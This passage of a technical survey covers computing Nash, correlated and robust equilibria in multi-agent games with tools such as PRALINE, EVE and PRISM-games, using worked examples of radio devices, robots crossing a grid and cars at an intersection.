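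Kupferman and colleagues also consider equilibria that tolerate faults. A profile is *t*-immune if no change of strategies by up to *t* players lowers any other player's payoff. In the cooperative version, the designer can look for a *t*-immune profile to suggest. But (Go, Help) is not even 1-immune, since player 2 can deprive player 1 of its payoff by refusing, and the two-step example has no other way to reach the goal.

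If engineers distrust only some agents, in the non-cooperative version they can give those agents an objective that is always true. Such an agent can never gain by changing its strategy, so anything it does may be part of a rational response, and the controller must cope with all its behaviour while still relying on the self-interest of the others. Engineers who are unsure about an agent's goal can also repeat rational verification with each plausible goal. This may show that the controller depends on a guess about the goal, but it can't uncover a goal that nobody thought of.

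Other methods don't require a theory of the agents' motives. Brenguier and colleagues describe strategies that minimise regret, the difference between what the controller gets and what it could have got had it known the other player's strategy in advance. In the original two-step example, Go has no regret, because Stop never does better. If Stop has a payoff of *s*, Stop's worst regret is 1 − *s*, when player 2 would have helped, and Go's worst regret is *s*, when player 2 refuses. Go is the better choice by this measure if *s* is below ½. However, the calculation leaves out any evidence that player 2 is likely to help.

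Brenguier and colleagues' beyond-worst-case synthesis uses such evidence. The engineer supplies a statistical model of the environment, for example from a town's traffic records. The algorithm looks for a strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff against every behaviour and has a higher expected payoff if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the controller may lose the extra payoff but keeps the guaranteed minimum.

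## Software that computes equilibria

PRALINE and EVE find pure Nash equilibria in graph games without random events. PRISM-games, which analyses one coalition against all the other players, can also compute equilibria, including in games with random events and mixed strategies.

### Games without chance

PRALINE, which Romain Brenguier published in 2013, looks for a pure Nash equilibrium in a concurrent game with any number of players. The user describes the game and gives every player a whole-number payoff for each state. Each player wants the highest payoff that it can make recur infinitely often, which generalises a Büchi objective. PRALINE solves the suspect game, so it can handle deviations that the other players can't trace to one player. It returns the equilibrium strategies, and the user can play against them.

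EVE, which Julian Gutierrez and colleagues published in 2018, takes a set of components and an LTL formula for each one's goal. It translates the goals into parity automata and combines them with the model of the components. For each possible set of winners, it solves a parity game for every loser, removes the moves from which a loser could profitably deviate, and searches for a play on which all the winners achieve their goals. EVE can also check whether a temporal property holds in some or all equilibria.

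MCMAS-SLK checks formulas of strategy logic, which has quantifiers over strategies. A user can write the definition of a Nash equilibrium as a formula and have the program check whether an equilibrium exists. None of these three programs handles games with random events (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, 2020).

### Concurrent stochastic games

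Since version 3.0, PRISM-games has supported concurrent stochastic games, in which the players move simultaneously and their combined actions determine the probability of each possible next state.

A player may be able to guarantee a different payoff when the players choose simultaneously instead of in turn. In one of the 2020 case studies, an investor picks a month in which to buy shares. A second investor can reduce the first one's profit by selling in the same month, and the market can sometimes bar an investor from buying. If the players decide in turn over three months, the first investor can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 by buying in the first month, but this rises to about 4.33 if they decide simultaneously. The first investor then buys in the first month with probability 0.49 and otherwise waits, so the second investor can't be sure of selling in the same month.

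The user writes the model as a set of modules, which are small programs with their own variables, and assigns modules to players. A query for an equilibrium between two robots looks like this:

`<<robot1:robot2>> max=? ( P[ !"crash" U<=10 "goal1" ] + P[ !"crash" U<=10 "goal2" ] )`

The colon separates players, or coalitions, with their own objectives. Here each robot's objective is to maximise its probability of reaching its goal within ten steps without a crash. PRISM-games returns the sum of the two probabilities in an equilibrium and, on request, the strategies. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, so it contains no empty threats. If there are several equilibria, the program chooses one with the highest total payoff, called a social-welfare equilibrium. If the objectives are costs, it chooses one with the lowest total.

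### One state as a two-by-two matrix

This example adapts a game from *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018). Two devices share a radio channel. Each has one message and enough energy for one transmission. In every time slot, each device either transmits or waits. A device that transmits alone always succeeds. If both transmit at once, both messages get through with probability 0.75, and otherwise both are lost. Each device's objective is to maximise the probability that its own message gets through before a deadline.

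PRISM-games starts at the deadline and works backwards, a method called backward induction. When one slot is left, the payoffs are as follows, with device 1's first.

| One slot left | Device 2 transmits | Device 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 transmits | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0) |
| Device 1 waits | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each device does better by transmitting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to transmit, which gives the state the value (0.75, 0.75). The program uses this value to fill in the matrix for two slots.

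| Two slots left | Device 2 transmits | Device 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 transmits | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 1) |
| Device 1 waits | (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) |

If only one device transmits now, the other can use the last slot alone, so both succeed. If both wait, they reach the state with one slot left, which is worth 0.75 to each.

This matrix has three equilibria. In two of them, one device transmits and the other waits, and each gets 1. The third is mixed. If device 2 transmits with probability *p*, device 1 gets 0.75*p* + (1 − *p*) by transmitting and *p* + 0.75(1 − *p*) by waiting. These payoffs are equal when *p* = ½, so if each device transmits with probability ½, each gets 0.875 and neither can gain by changing its strategy. The totals are 2, 2 and 1.75, and the program chooses an equilibrium with a total of 2.

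Both devices have to use the same equilibrium. If each follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, they transmit together and succeed with probability 0.75. If each lets the other go first, they both transmit in the last slot, with the same result.

The worst-case analysis of the same state assumes that device 2 cares only about making device 1 fail. Device 1 can then guarantee 0.875 by tossing a fair coin, compared with 1 in the equilibrium. With *k* slots left, it can guarantee 1 − 1/(4*k*), so extra time helps even when device 2 can transmit only once. In the last slot, both analyses give 0.75.

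The result also depends on the devices' objectives. If each device's objective is to be among the first to get a message through, a device that waits while the other transmits fails. Both therefore transmit immediately, and each succeeds with probability 0.75 however many slots are left.

### Larger matrices and games without a deadline

To find the equilibrium with the highest total, PRISM-games first finds all the equilibria of a state's matrix. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Each time the solver finds an equilibrium, PRISM-games adds constraints that exclude it and searches again.

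The search can take a long time. With two actions, a strategy may use the first, the second or both with positive probability, so for two players the solver has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations to check. With 16 actions each, it has about 4.3 billion. Running time also depends on the number of equilibria. With 12 actions per player, the solver took 46 seconds on a randomly generated game with 27 equilibria, but 6,368 seconds on another game with 523,251 equilibria. These times are for a single matrix, and a game on a graph needs a new matrix for each state in each round.

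If there is no deadline, PRISM-games uses value iteration, building the matrices in the same way but continuing until the total payoff in each state barely changes. It compares totals because individual payoffs may differ between equally good equilibria. The results are approximate, so the strategies form an ε-equilibrium, in which a player may still gain up to ε by changing strategy. As in zero-sum games, the stopping rule does not bound the error in the values, but in the 2020 study the computed ε was 0 for every case study without a deadline.

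This method requires that every player's success or failure is eventually settled with probability 1, whatever the players do. Otherwise, the values may oscillate forever. The radio game without a deadline fails this condition because both devices could wait forever, so the modeller would have to change the game, for example by adding a deadline.

The answers PRISM-games gives may not fully apply to selfish agents, because once one player's objective has been settled, the program has that player help the other. Helping is consistent with equilibrium, since that player has nothing left to gain or lose, but a selfish player would have no reason to do it. In the two-step example with Exploit, the program would choose (Go, Help) because it has the highest total, even though Exploit is just as good for player 2.

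PRISM-games also chooses the equilibrium with the highest total separately in each state, which may not give the highest total for the whole game. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, describe these equilibria as locally optimal. Suppose two players first play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains 1 by confessing, and then a second game with two equilibria, one that gives each player 2 and another that gives each player 0. They could deter each other from confessing by threatening to play the worse equilibrium afterwards, because a player who confessed would gain 1 but then lose 2. But PRISM-games always selects the better equilibrium in the second game, so the players cannot make this threat and both confess.

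### Robots crossing a grid

In the 2020 paper's first case study, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each has to reach the corner where the other started. A robot can move horizontally, vertically or diagonally towards its goal. With probability 0.25, obstacles push it in a direction next to the intended one. The robots crash if they enter the same cell.

The worst-case analysis assumes that robot 2 tries to prevent robot 1 from reaching its goal, whereas in the equilibrium both robots try to reach their goals. The following are the probabilities that robot 1 reaches its goal without a crash when there is no time limit.

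| Grid | Worst-case guarantee | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.912 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.939 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.958 | 1 |

The gain shrinks from about 9 percentage points to 4 because a larger grid gives robot 1 more room to avoid an attacker.

A tight time limit creates a conflict between the robots. On a grid with an odd number of rows, they meet in the middle if both follow the diagonal. If both take a longer route, either can improve its chances by switching to the diagonal. When the limit allows a small detour, one robot follows the diagonal in equilibrium and the other takes a longer route, with a higher risk of running out of time. The robots are identical, so swapping their roles gives another equilibrium with the same total. The program has no basis for choosing between these two equilibria, but both robots have to follow the same one.

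Computing an equilibrium took much longer than computing a worst-case guarantee for robot 1 on the same grid.

| Objective | Grid | States | Worst case | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrive within 24 steps without a crash | 24 × 24 | 330,626 | 232 s | 1,740 s |
| minimise the expected number of steps | 16 × 16 | 65,026 | 104 s | 3,284 s |

### Users sharing a radio channel

In a larger radio example, three users each have one message to send using the slotted ALOHA protocol. The protocol divides time into slots, and a message is less likely to get through if several users transmit in the same slot. After each failure, a user waits a random number of slots, and the range of possible waits doubles with each failure up to a limit. In the 2020 study, user 1 acts alone, while users 2 and 3 form a coalition.

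The equilibrium strategies resemble those of the two devices. When there is plenty of time, the users send in different slots. When there are two users and a deadline, one first lets the other try alone. If that attempt fails, both transmit, because neither has time to wait.

The largest version has 3.3 million states, ten times as many as the largest robot grid, and 17.8 million transitions. PRISM-games took 2,850 seconds to find an equilibrium in which both sides minimise their expected sending times. The players in this model rarely have a choice. Each side has an average of barely more than one available action per state, compared with nearly three for each robot on the 24 × 24 grid. Kwiatkowska and colleagues estimate that if players have choices in almost every state, PRISM-games can find equilibria within two hours only for models with tens of thousands of states, although a few of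 their own instances were larger. The number of states alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a game is to solve.

### A shared signal

In the radio game with two slots, the devices need a way to agree on who goes first, and a correlated equilibrium provides one. A shared random signal gives each player a recommended action, and no player can gain by deviating from it if the others follow theirs. A traffic light works this way, since a driver who sees green expects drivers on the other road to see red.

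Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the signal recommends the combination of actions *a*. For every player *i*, every recommended action *aᵢ* and every alternative *aᵢ′*, the probabilities must satisfy

Σ *p*(*aᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ) · [*u*ᵢ(*aᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*aᵢ′*, *a*₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations *a*₋ᵢ of the other players' actions and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. In other words, a player who is told to play *aᵢ* expects at least as much from obeying as from switching to *aᵢ′*. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these conditions, with each player's recommendation drawn independently.

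The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities *p*(*a*), so a linear program can find the one with the highest total payoff without listing all the equilibria. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added this method to PRISM-games, along with the option to choose a socially fair equilibrium, which minimises the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

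The example has three cars at an intersection. Car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3. A car that gets through safely receives 5, a car that yields receives −5, and if all three yield, each receives −10. Crashes carry penalties of between 100 and 1,000.

| Equilibrium | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest total, with or without a signal | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| fairest without a signal | −9.25 | −9.93 | −9.32 |
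| fairest with a signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a signal, a fair coin decides whether car 2 goes or cars 1 and 3 go. Without one, the cars can make their payoffs nearly equal only by choosing independently, and they almost always yield because the penalty for a crash is so large. The signal therefore raises each car's payoff in the fairest result by more than 9. The total payoff with the signal is still lower than in the equilibrium in which car 2 always yields, at 0 instead of 5.

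Fairness changes the total sending time much less on the ALOHA channel, by under 2%. The equilibrium with the lowest total gives the users a fixed order, so the last user waits longest. In the fair correlated equilibrium, a random signal determines who sends next, and users who have had fewer chances gradually become more likely to be chosen. All users then have the same expected time.

Correlated equilibria are also much faster to compute than Nash equilibria. For one set of three-player, one-shot games with four actions per player, finding the best Nash equilibrium took 598.5 seconds and finding the best correlated equilibrium took 0.08 seconds. With eight players and two actions each, the search for a Nash equilibrium exceeded its 30-minute limit, while the linear program for the correlated equilibrium took 0.3 seconds. On an ALOHA model with four users and 68,689 states, the computation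 took 1,043 seconds for Nash equilibria and 59 seconds for correlated equilibria.

A system that uses a correlated equilibrium needs a component that sends the signal, and the agents must trust that it draws the recommendations with the stated probabilities. A signal also can't replace a penalty when an agent prefers one action whatever the others do. In the example of two houses with solar panels, house 1 would stay in slot 1 whatever recommendation it received, so a signal can't produce the schedule that imports no energy.

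### Probabilities known only within intervals

All these results depend on the probabilities in the model, which an engineer may know only approximately. Measurements may show, for example, that a robot goes off course in roughly a quarter of its moves. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) therefore lets the user give an interval for each probability.

In a zero-sum game, the algorithm can handle the uncertainty by adding an imaginary player, called nature, that chooses the worst probabilities for player 1. Nature and the opponent have the same goal, so the game still has two sides. In He and Parker's tests, this at most doubled the running time.

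When probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, a robust Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within those intervals. Such a profile may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for each particular choice. Suppose a device can send a message on channel 1, which works with probability 0.5, or on channel 2, which works with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Channel 2 is better if its true probability is 0.6, but channel 1 is better if it is 0.4, and randomizing between them is worse than using the better channel in both cases. The game therefore has no robust equilibrium, although channel 1 is the obvious cautious choice because it guarantees a success probability of 0.5.

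The algorithm updates each state in four steps.

1. For every combination of actions, choose the probabilities within the intervals that give the players the lowest total payoff.
2. Build the state's matrix from these probabilities and find its Nash equilibria.
3. For each equilibrium, check whether any player could gain by deviating under some other probabilities within the intervals. If so, discard it.
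4. Among the remaining equilibria, choose the one with the highest total.

If step 3 discards every equilibrium, the computation ends without an answer. Step 3 is necessary because the probabilities that are worst for the total may not be the ones that make deviating most profitable. For the same reason, the reported payoffs bound only the total. Under other probabilities in the intervals, one player may get less than its reported payoff while another gets more.

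He and Parker took models from the 2020 study and let the probabilities in the models below vary by up to 0.01 in either direction. The robots have 12 steps to cross a 12 × 12 grid, and each robot's payoff is its probability of arriving without a crash. In the radio models, one user and a coalition of two maximise the number of messages they send within a limited number of slots.

| Model | States | Total, exact probabilities | Total, intervals | Time, exact | Time, intervals |
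|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid | 20,450 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 9 s | 2,896 s |
| Radio, 10 units of energy per user | 10,591 | 26.10 | 25.88 | 578 s | 614 s |
| Radio, 15 units of energy per user | 33,886 | 34.35 | 34.06 | 1,148 s | 6,109 s |

The totals for the radio users fall by less than 1%, but the total for the robots falls by almost a fifth, because small errors accumulate over 12 steps and the robots have almost no time to recover from a wrong move. An engineer who relied on the exact model could therefore greatly overestimate the robots' total. The method has so far been implemented only for two players or coalitions.

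### Comparison with two-player tools

Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that when players have choices in almost every state, software can compute worst-case guarantees within two hours for models with up to hundreds of thousands of states. The limit for equilibria is about a tenth of that. The difference can disappear when players rarely have a choice, as in the largest ALOHA model. The following table lists some of the larger radio-channel models in the published measurements. The times are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different computers and objectives.

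| Result computed | Players or coalitions with their own objectives | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | 2, with opposite objectives | 3,334,681 | 4,151 s |
| Nash equilibrium | 2 | 3,334,681 | 2,850 s |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 159,892 | 1,028 s |
| Correlated equilibrium | 5 | 1,797,742 | 4,937 s |
| Robust Nash equilibrium | 2 | 33,886 | 6,109 s |

The tools' applications also differ in how close they are to real equipment. Researchers used TIGA to design a controller for HYDAC's oil pump and connected Stratego to real heating valves, whereas the case studies for equilibria in PRISM-games are models of protocols, robots and investors. The solar-house study had an industrial partner, but its results cover at most four of the eight houses.

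Prototypes built on parts of PRISM-games come closer to realistic systems in one respect, because they handle agents that observe their surroundings through neural networks, in an environment with infinitely many states. In one case study, two aircraft are on a possible collision course. Neural networks in each aircraft recommend whether to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses an acceleration. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that equilibrium strategies can bring the aircraft to a safe vertical distance sooner than the worst-case analysis suggests, because both pilots want to avoid a collision. The equilibrium analysis covers only a few seconds of flight.

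Collective adaptive systems often have far more agents than any of these models. Computing a correlated equilibrium avoids the search for Nash equilibria, but the linear program still has a variable for every combination of actions. In a state where every agent chooses between two actions, 10 agents have 1,024 combinations and 30 have more than a billion. Grouping agents into coalitions reduces the number of objectives but not the number of combinations, and it assumes that the members of a coalition share a goal.

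PRALINE, EVE and PRISM-games also require a fixed list of players, so none of them directly handles agents that join or leave while the system runs. A modeller can include every agent that might appear and mark some as absent, but this requires an upper limit on the number of agents and makes the model larger. The population-control method for yeast cells works for any number of agents, but only if they are identical and have no goals of their own.

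The strategies that PRISM-games computes may depend on the complete state of the game, so each agent has to observe everything relevant about the others. Two robots on a small grid may be able to do this, but a household that doesn't know when its neighbours plan to run their washing machines can't follow such a strategy unless someone tells it.
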